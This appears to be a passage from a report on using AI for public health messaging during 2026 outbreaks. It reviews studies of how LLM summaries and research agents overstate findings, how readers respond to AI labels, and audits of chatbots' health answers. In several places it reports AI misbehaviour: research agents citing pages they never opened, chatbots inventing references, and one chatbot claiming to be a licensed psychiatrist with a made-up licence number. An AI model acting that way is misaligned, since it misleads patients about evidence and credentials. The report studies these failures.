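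They also compared LLM summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio between the shares of summaries with generalised conclusions is smaller than this ratio of odds. If the experts' share were 30%, for example, the LLMs' share would be about 68%.

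This standard is strict, because changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as overgeneralising even if the evidence justifies the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence did, so their figures measure how often models departed from the source, not how often the models were wrong. The three categories also don't directly cover the change from association to cause, which is perhaps the most dangerous step in the drip example.

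An AI summary can match a paper's abstract and still overstate the findings, because a model given just the abstract can't include caveats that appear only later in the paper.

### Do newer models still overstate findings?

The closest 2026 test measures certainty rather than scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain. The table shows results for three of the larger models rewriting scientific findings as newspaper text.

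| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Overstatement is still common but not universal. GPT-5.4 made findings sound weaker twice as often as it made them sound stronger. Newspaper style may explain some of the changes, but only 24% of human-written news texts about the same findings differed from the original in certainty. Claude did well in the 2025 study, but on this task the small Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty in half of its news rewrites.

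The bias towards greater certainty was more consistent when models worked on whole abstracts. Five models, most of them smaller ones, changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues checked this part of their method against human judgements less thoroughly than the single-sentence part, and even for single sentences, people often disagreed about which version sounded more certain.

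Repeated rewriting by AI can make a finding sound more and more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the stated certainty in 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. An outbreak finding can easily be rewritten several times, from abstract to review to situation report to leaflet.

AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations also overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main claims of seven such systems with the documents they cited. On one set of research questions, 27% of claims from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially stronger than the evidence, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The questions were not specifically about health.

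### Ways to keep a summary close to its source

A specific instruction works better than a general request for accuracy. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original level of certainty. In news rewriting, this cut the share of sentences with changed certainty from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. But an agency can't rely on these errors cancelling out, because a reader may see only one of the messages.

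Some software lets users set a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. In contrast, Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty at 0. The two studies used different tasks and models, so staff would have to test the setting on their own summaries.

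A separate checking step looks more promising. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and other recent models whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. For questions taken from newly accepted papers, the models' answers included 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

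These questions were about language models, not medicine, but a health agency could easily try the method. After drafting a summary, staff could give the model one sentence at a time with the source passage and ask whether the population, the tense and the strength of the claim match the source. A person would then check the sentences the model flags and a sample of the others.

### Plain-language versions and translation

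Belem and colleagues found that when five AI models simplified sentences from radiology reports for patients, they changed the certainty of 13% to 27% of the sentences. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports an even better result for LLMs. Their scientific summaries of prostate cancer research were rated 89% faithful to their sources, compared with 62% for plain-language summaries by human experts. But there were only ten LLM summaries of each type, scientific and plain-language, and the human ones came from a different collection of papers. Comparing scientific summaries with plain-language ones could also favor the LLMs, because plain-language writers often add background that isn't in the paper, which a strict check could count as unfaithful.

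The same study found the LLM's plain-language versions easier to read than the human ones. The LLM versions still averaged only 42 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text and scores from 30 to 50 usually count as difficult. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) note in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* that studies have found Cochrane's own human-written summaries generally hard to read too.

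Translation adds another risk, because languages express doubt in different ways. Belem and colleagues tested only English. They cite research by Mohamed and colleagues on how facts and meaning change when text is translated repeatedly, but even a translation that keeps every fact can drop a word like "may". Before sending a Swahili or Lingala version of a message, an agency could ask a bilingual health worker how certain each claim sounds in both languages.

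### How readers rate AI-written messages

*Working with AI to persuade*, an early experiment by Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), compared ten COVID-19 vaccination messages by GPT-3, a 2020 model, with ten from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each of 852 Americans rated one message without being told who wrote it.

| Average rating | CDC, vaccinated readers | GPT-3, vaccinated readers | CDC, unvaccinated readers | GPT-3, unvaccinated readers |
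|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (out of 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| Strength of argument (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.17 | 2.76 | 3.05 |
| Attitude to vaccination (nine-point scale) | 3.46 | 3.61 | −0.39 | 0.50 |

GPT-3's messages scored higher overall on all three measures. Most of the differences were small, but unvaccinated readers' attitudes were 0.89 points more favourable after a GPT-3 message than after a CDC one.

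The comparison favoured GPT-3 because the researchers had chosen ten of its best messages. Its other attempts varied widely, and some were factually wrong. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before COVID-19 existed. The experiment shows that a model with no knowledge of a disease can write appealing messages about it if people discard the bad ones, but readers' ratings don't show which messages are accurate.

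Later studies with newer models found similar but less clear results. *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (2025) found that readers rated vaccine messages slightly higher after ChatGPT had reworked them. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025), 60 people compared messages about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. GPT-4 did better on some topics, such as side effects and stigma, and human writers did better on others. Agencies can reasonably expect an LLM to produce a usable first draft, but not one that is always more persuasive than a human writer's.

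### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

Karinshak and colleagues then showed readers the same messages with different source labels. Readers liked messages less when they were labeled as coming from AI than when they were labeled as coming from the CDC. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) separated the effect of the label from the effect of the writing.

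| Trust (out of 5) | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by an LLM | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Readers trusted the LLM's text slightly more, whichever label it had. The AI label lowered trust by 0.20 to 0.25 points, about two to four times the effect of who actually wrote the text, but trust stayed fairly high.

Other experiments found no effect from labelling text as AI-written. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults short texts about nutrition written by ChatGPT. Half of the readers saw a note stating that ChatGPT had written the text. The note did not change how much they trusted the text or whether they planned to follow it. But only 41.5% of the readers who saw the note could later identify AI as the source. Those who could tended to have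 more education and know more about nutrition.

Readers who notice an AI label may still find the message convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 95% of participants who saw a label believed it. The public policy messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

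Health corrections may be more sensitive to AI labels. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. The review also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an LLM. The conversations weakened participants' belief in the theories, and did so more when participants thought they were talking to a person.

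Disclosing the use of AI seems to reduce trust in an agency only slightly, if at all. Hiding it could reduce trust much more if a journalist found out. The labels in these experiments presented AI as the author, whereas an agency could truthfully write "Drafted with AI and checked by the Ministry of Health". That label might reduce trust less because it names an institution that takes responsibility. Labels offer little protection against bad advice, since many readers miss them and others are persuaded anyway.

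### Firm messages and provisional ones

Health officials have long disagreed about how much doubt to express in public. Some favor simple, firm messages because frightened people need to know what to do and may ignore advice that sounds unsure. Others prefer to say openly that advice is provisional, because evidence changes and people who took earlier advice as a promise may stop listening when officials revise it.

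Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, provide some support for both sides. They showed 432 people research conclusions in three forms: a general statement ("statins reduce"), the past tense ("statins reduced"), and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". They also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, whose answers are included in the wording effects below. Compared with the general statement, hedging lowered credibility slightly, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the past tense raised it slightly, by 0.05. The effect of hedging on credibility did not differ significantly between laypeople and scientists.

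The type of hedge probably matters. When asked which wording would best report a result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the general statement. Many thought "might" was too vague. ChatGPT-5 chose the general statement 52% of the time, often because it sounded confident and clear. An agency that lets a model pick the wording may get a style that few readers would choose.

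Laypeople also took general statements to apply more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A scientist who approves an AI draft may read "early fluids reduce deaths" as referring to the patients in the study, while the public may read it as referring to everyone.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty about numbers also reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of as a numerical range. For an outbreak, "between 900 and 1,200 cases" is therefore probably better than "about 1,000 cases, but this is uncertain".

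Admitting uncertainty helps when the facts later change. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Some read a version that expressed certainty and others read one that expressed uncertainty, then all of them read conflicting information. Those who had read the version expressing certainty lost more trust in the government and became less willing to get vaccinated than the others.

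In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) found a similar trade-off in five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty of COVID-19 forecasts could raise support in the short term, but later reversals could reduce that gain or damage trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some situations.

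Both experiments involved revised facts or forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react when an agency changes its instructions, as WHO did with Ervebo in August. People might react more strongly if they had already followed the old advice, especially if it had cost them money or kept them from their family.

For outbreaks that change as fast as this one, the evidence favours giving firm instructions while saying that the reasons for them may change. A message about the Ervebo vaccine could read: "Keep following the Ebola safety rules, even if you have had this vaccine. We are testing whether it protects against this virus and expect results in early 2027." If the results are good, the agency can announce them without retracting its earlier message.

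LLMs may need explicit instructions to write this way. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Both conditions are likely in an epidemic.

### From ratings to behaviour

Most of these experiments measured what people thought of a message. Two randomised trials asked people what they intended to do, which is closer to measuring behaviour. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared an expert-written page for patients with a message written by GPT-4.1 and a conversation with GPT-4.1. The model received the expert page and personal details such as the reader's age, education and politics. Both AI versions raised people's intention to take a stool test more than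 the expert page did, but neither raised their intention to have a colonoscopy more than the page did. The expert page was the same for everyone, so the trial can't separate the effect of personal tailoring from the effect of the AI's writing.

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) studied parents' HPV vaccination intentions by assigning 1,297 participants to official materials, one of two chatbots or no message. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 930 parents, the chatbots raised intentions compared with no message but did no better than the official materials. The chatbots' effect also faded within 15 days, while the effect of the official materials lasted at least 45 days.

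Dropout makes the immediate results harder to interpret. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups gave no answer to the main question, compared with 13% of those who received official materials and 10% of those who received nothing. If the most sceptical parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, the chatbots would look more persuasive than they were.

Even a lasting change in intention may not lead to a vaccination, because a better message can't fix problems of access. The clinic may be too far away or have no doses, and during the Ebola epidemic fighting may block the road.

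An agency could measure behaviour directly by texting two versions of a message to randomly chosen phone numbers and counting the calls to its hotline from each group. If 2% of people would call after one version and 2.5% after the other, the agency would need about 14,000 numbers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more people than any of these experiments had, but not many for a national text-message campaign.

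## Audits of AI answers to the public's health questions

About a third of US adults said in a March 2026 poll that they used AI for health information or advice (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*). In the best-known audit of chatbots' health answers, experts judged half the answers problematic, but the researchers had deliberately picked subjects full of misinformation and ran the test in February 2025. Newer audits have mostly found fewer errors, but they used easier questions. Nobody seems to have published an audit of what chatbots told people about hantavirus or Ebola during the 2026 outbreaks.

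### How an audit works

Researchers start with a list of questions. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions* (Yilmaz Bozok, Acar and colleagues, 2026) used 40 common questions about breast cancer from Turkish online sources. Other researchers write their own questions or have an LLM write them.

The researchers then put every question to every chatbot and save the answers, along with the date and the model version. The version can be hard to identify. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* tested the free public versions and listed the model behind each one except Microsoft's Copilot, which did not specify its model. Answers can also vary between users. KFF, a US health policy organisation, gave this as one reason not to generalise from its own test, which a single person carried out.

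Finally, experts grade the answers, ideally without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Yilmaz Bozok and colleagues removed the chatbots' names and had four surgeons score each answer on a five-point scale. Other teams sort answers into categories such as "problematic", and their results then depend heavily on how they define each category. An answer that is correct but leaves out a side effect might pass in one audit and fail in another.

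### The BMJ Open audit

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published their audit in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, they asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. Graders also looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones.

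CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that two experts in each subject graded the answers. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic. HealthDay explains that "somewhat problematic" answers lacked full context, while highly problematic ones were inaccurate or misleading. The 19.6% figure is therefore closer to the share of answers most people would call wrong.

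The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. One example in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) is "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" A good answer has to challenge the assumption that raw milk has health benefits before giving any advice. Tiller told HealthDay that the questions reflected how people often search online, but he and his colleagues acknowledged that many real questions are not adversarial and that their approach may have overstated the problem. Both points are reasonable, since people do ask about raw milk but probably ask about fevers and side effects more often.

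The overall share of problematic answers depends on the mix of questions. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 22% of the vaccine answers and 26% of the cancer answers were problematic, which is 24 of 100 answers. That leaves 100 problematic answers among the 150 on the other three subjects, or 67%. If four-fifths of the questions had been about vaccines and cancer, the same rates would have made about a third of all answers problematic instead of half.

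The vaccine figure is the most relevant of these for an outbreak, but it may be too optimistic. Scientists have published a great deal about common vaccines but very little about whether Ervebo protects people from Bundibugyo.

Question format also made a large difference. Closed questions asked the chatbot to choose from set responses, often with only one correct answer, while open-ended questions typically asked for a list. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. This may be partly because a list contains more claims. If each item in a list of ten has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 26% of such lists would contain at least one error.

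Differences between the chatbots were less clear. *New study* (Fox, 2026) reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. Each chatbot gave only 50 answers, so the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% confidence interval for Grok of 43% to 72%. The researchers found no significant difference in overall quality, although Grok gave more answers rated highly problematic than would be expected by chance.

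Readers would have had trouble checking the answers. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list, and some references were invented. The answers rarely included caveats, and readers would need some university education to understand them. Only two of the 250 questions led to a refusal, both from Meta AI.

### Old tests and new products

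The results were 14 months old when the journal published them and 22 months old by December 2026. Delays like this are common. Yilmaz Bozok and colleagues asked their breast cancer questions on 13 August 2025, and their paper came out 13 months later.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. For each paper that named a model in its title or abstract, they measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

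Some increase was inevitable because models that get no further releases keep ageing. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. Moving to newer models therefore offset a little over half of the ageing.

Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest evidence, tested the oldest models of any type of original research. The median trial studied a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, and 62% of trials studied a model family that its developer had discontinued. Only half of the trials that named a model specified it precisely enough to identify it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the length of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But that comparison included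 only 22 trials.

The true delay may be somewhat shorter. About 2,000 of the records named "GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT", which the researchers treated as a single old model family. But the ChatGPT product has since run on many other models, so a paper whose abstract mentions only "ChatGPT" may have tested a much newer one. This would especially affect trials, which were the least likely to specify a version.

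The BMJ Open audit is useful as a guide to what to test, such as questions with false assumptions and requests for lists and references, but it can't show how often the chatbots of December 2026 give bad answers. The most informative follow-up, which would also be cheap, is to put the same 50 questions to current models and have experts grade the answers by the same rules. Without that, nobody can tell whether a change in results comes from progress in the models or from different questions.

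### What newer audits found

The newer results are generally better. In the breast cancer study, the median accuracy score was 4.75 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 4.25 for Gemini. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 audit of answers about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight of 44 answers (18%) and no potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none, but with 11 answers each, their true error rates could be as high as about 28%.

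These are ordinary questions about well-understood conditions, so they should be easier to answer than a question about how much raw milk to drink. The rankings change from one audit to the next. Gemini did badly on wrist injuries, but it had the best overall results for safety and accuracy in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which tested five chatbots in April 2026. The researchers warned that their findings depended on the date, language, interface and wording of the prompts. An agency should not choose or recommend a chatbot because it did best in one audit.

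References have improved less. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which makes those answers harder to check but avoids directing readers to papers that don't exist.

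Real sources can also lead chatbots to give misleading answers. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes an audit of how six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, answered questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private clinics, some of it about stem cell treatment. Stem cells were also one of the weaker subjects in the BMJ Open audit. A newer model won't necessarily solve this, because clinics that sell a treatment have an incentive to publish many web pages about it.

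### Thirty-seven questions for America.gov

One way to keep out such pages is to restrict a chatbot to official sources. The US government took this approach with America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot bases its answers on official government sources and that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

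On the day the government's America.gov chatbot launched, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Céline Gounder, an epidemiologist and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) found that it got some things right and others wrong, and pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

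America.gov is difficult to grade because the official pages may themselves be wrong or out of date. An audit should therefore grade each answer twice, once for agreement with the official source and once for agreement with the scientific evidence. If an answer contradicts the source, the developers have to fix the chatbot, but if it matches the source and contradicts the evidence, the agency has to fix its page.

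One person's test of 37 questions can reveal serious errors but can't establish an error rate. The chatbot also changed almost at once. At first, it contradicted President Trump on subjects such as the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it then stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered. This doesn't show that the health answers changed too, only how quickly they could. Someone would have to repeat Gounder's questions every week to track any changes.

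### False claims about hantavirus, and the missing audits

Misinformation about an outbreak can spread before any audit is ready. In May 2026, passengers on the cruise ship MV Hondius fell ill with Andes virus, a hantavirus that can occasionally spread between people. The outbreak caused at least 13 cases and three deaths, according to the review *Hantaviruses*, and there is no approved treatment or vaccine. WHO received the first report on 2 May, and by 6 May a Texas doctor was promoting ivermectin as a treatment. The next day, she offered to sell it without a prescription to her followers in Texas.

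KFF's *Hantavirus Outbreak Revives COVID-Era False Health Claims* describes the main false claims. Each contained some truth, which could easily mislead both chatbots and people.

| False claim | What is true | Why the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ivermectin should work because it stops RNA viruses from copying themselves in the cell nucleus | Some laboratory and animal studies suggest that the drug affects how viruses replicate | Hantavirus replicates outside the nucleus, and there is no evidence that the drug works against it |
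| COVID-19 vaccines caused the outbreak | A Pfizer document on its vaccine trials lists hantavirus infection | The list shows conditions that researchers planned to watch for, not ones that occurred |
| Someone planned the outbreak | Researchers announced early work on a hantavirus vaccine in 2024 | Scientists have worked on such vaccines for decades because the virus was already known |

A chatbot with web search could find the Pfizer document, confirm that hantavirus is on the list and still give a badly misleading answer if it didn't explain what the list was for.

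Similar stories had circulated during COVID-19. In Scientific American's *The hantavirus outbreak is reviving some of the worst COVID conspiracies* (2026), the epidemiologist Katrine Wallace said that this kind of thinking can spread to a new health threat within hours. *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours* (Gounder, 2026) reports the same speed after WHO declared the Ebola emergency. AI may also have helped spread the hantavirus claims. Experts cited in HIFA's *New York Times* (2026), a set of extracts from the newspaper's coverage, said that AI tools made it easier for influencers and others to post false messages.

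No published study seems to have tested how AI systems handled the false claims about hantavirus or Ebola. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026), one of the two closest tests, took 15 questions about bird flu from online discussions and asked each one 30 times, as well as in five reworded forms. Software measured how similar the answers were in meaning, and both models were highly consistent overall.

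A model can be consistently wrong, and the researchers present their method as a step to take before experts judge accuracy. Like a search by meaning, this software can overlook a changed number, so it would probably treat "stay home for 21 days" and "stay home for 12 days" as nearly the same answer.

The other test covered recent misinformation, though not medical misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its corrections. So even a well-known organisation's online correction does not guarantee that a model will answer correctly.

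A health agency could prepare an audit before the next outbreak and start it on the first day. WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) lists what people were discussing when the DRC confirmed the Ebola outbreak, including its origin, symptoms, how it spreads, the affected areas and what to do about a suspected case. Staff could turn these topics into 20 or 30 questions, add that week's false claims, and ask AI tools about them every day in the local languages. The audit would show how many answers were wrong and, unlike the audits above, how many days each error lasted after the evidence or advice changed.

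### Harm that leaves no record

DeVerna and colleagues argue that much of the harm from AI health advice is invisible to the institutions that are supposed to prevent it.

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors did not learn that he had used ChatGPT until days into his treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation. So nobody can tell whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose, or gave a warning that he overlooked.

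Normally, only the user and the company can see a conversation with a commercial chatbot. Other sources of harm to patients usually leave a record. Doctors write notes, drug side effects go into a public reporting system, and regulators can look at misleading advertisements. Chatbot users may not notice bad advice either, since a person wrongly reassured about a symptom may never connect the conversation with a late diagnosis.

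DeVerna and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Users would have a right to their own health conversations with AI, so that they could show them to a doctor.
- Users and companies would report harmful exchanges to a system like the one for drug side effects, including exchanges that a company had flagged internally.
- Independent researchers would get continuing access to data from chatbots in use, in every language the chatbots serve.
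- Chatbots would answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies had vetted.
- Companies would face the same liability for bad medical advice as doctors do.

The reporting system would be the most useful of these in an outbreak. If a chatbot told hundreds of people they could stop watching for Ebola symptoms after nine days, no single clinic would see the pattern, but a central office might see it within a week.

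Reports would be much less useful for measuring how common harm is. Suppose an office receives 500 reports in a month with 50 million health conversations, or one report per 100,000 conversations. If people report only one in every hundred harmful exchanges, the real rate of harm is one in 1,000. The number of reports would also jump after a news story about chatbots, even if the answers had not changed. People would have no reason to report when a chatbot persuaded them to go to hospital. Researchers would need a random sample of conversations to estimate how often chatbots harm or help people.

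DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample creates a privacy problem. Health conversations can include symptoms, diagnoses and details of family life, and removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous in a village with two Ebola cases. They also doubt that a legal right to data would be sufficient, because large platforms have fallen well short of the European Union's existing access rules.

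Limiting chatbots to vetted sources could backfire in an emergency. Medical societies had probably published very little about Bundibugyo in May 2026, so a chatbot under this rule might have had no answer when people most wanted one. Adding WHO and health ministries to the approved list would help, but America.gov shows the weakness of relying only on official sources.

Liability is the most contested proposal. Companies might respond to the threat of lawsuits by refusing health questions, which would most hurt people who can't afford a doctor. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some doctors think chatbots already break medical licensing laws. Pennsylvania is making a similar argument in a lawsuit against Character.AI. The state says one of the company's chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The company says its characters are fictional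 and carry disclaimers.

A German case suggests that disclaimers may not be enough to free a company from responsibility for its AI's answers. In May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that telling users to check them removes Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not health, but DeVerna and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's medical answers.

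### What people would read instead

Whether a chatbot with a 20% error rate does more harm than good depends on what it replaces. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* reports research suggesting that AI may be more accurate than search engines on health questions. One of the researchers, Marcos Fernández-Pichel, praised GPT-4's clear answer that no credible evidence links vaccines to autism, but said that in other cases the model misunderstood the question or departed from medical guidelines.

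Many people get health advice from much weaker sources. Four in ten US adults get some from influencers or podcasts, according to a Pew Research Center analysis that KFF summarises, although only one in ten of those who do trust all or most of it. During the hantavirus outbreak, someone looking on social media might have found an offer of ivermectin before any official advice.

Even institutions make mistakes when they summarise research. The publisher's press release on the BMJ Open audit gives 58% as Grok's share of highly problematic answers, but that appears to be its share of all problematic answers. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* seems to describe the same audit, but reports that about 20% of the incorrect answers were potentially dangerous. In the audit, about 20% of all answers were highly problematic, twice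 as many as the university's figure implies.

Whether a chatbot improves the advice people get depends on what they would use instead. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people in an Ebola area ask a chatbot whether they should go to a treatment centre, and 5% of them get bad advice. Without the chatbot, some would call a hotline that gives bad advice 1% of the time, and the rest would rely on social media posts that are wrong 15% of the time.

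| People who would have called the hotline | Bad advice without the chatbot | Bad advice with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 122 | 50 |
| 600 | 66 | 50 |
| 800 | 38 | 50 |

A chatbot that helps where few people would have called the hotline does harm where most would have. AI appears to replace professional care sometimes. George Washington University cites survey data indicating that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a healthcare provider because of a chatbot's advice. Some probably didn't need to see one, but the figure doesn't show how many did.

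Quick, private answers are valuable in an epidemic. In the poll that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 65% of those who used AI for health advice gave speed as a major reason, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Someone afraid of neighbours finding out about a fever may ask a chatbot days before calling a health worker. If the answer is to go to a treatment centre immediately, arriving days earlier could save the person's life and protect their family.

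People with the fewest alternatives to chatbots may also get the worst answers from them. DeVerna and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots' answers to health questions were substantially less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English. A health ministry whose public asks questions in Swahili or Lingala therefore can't rely on an audit done in English.
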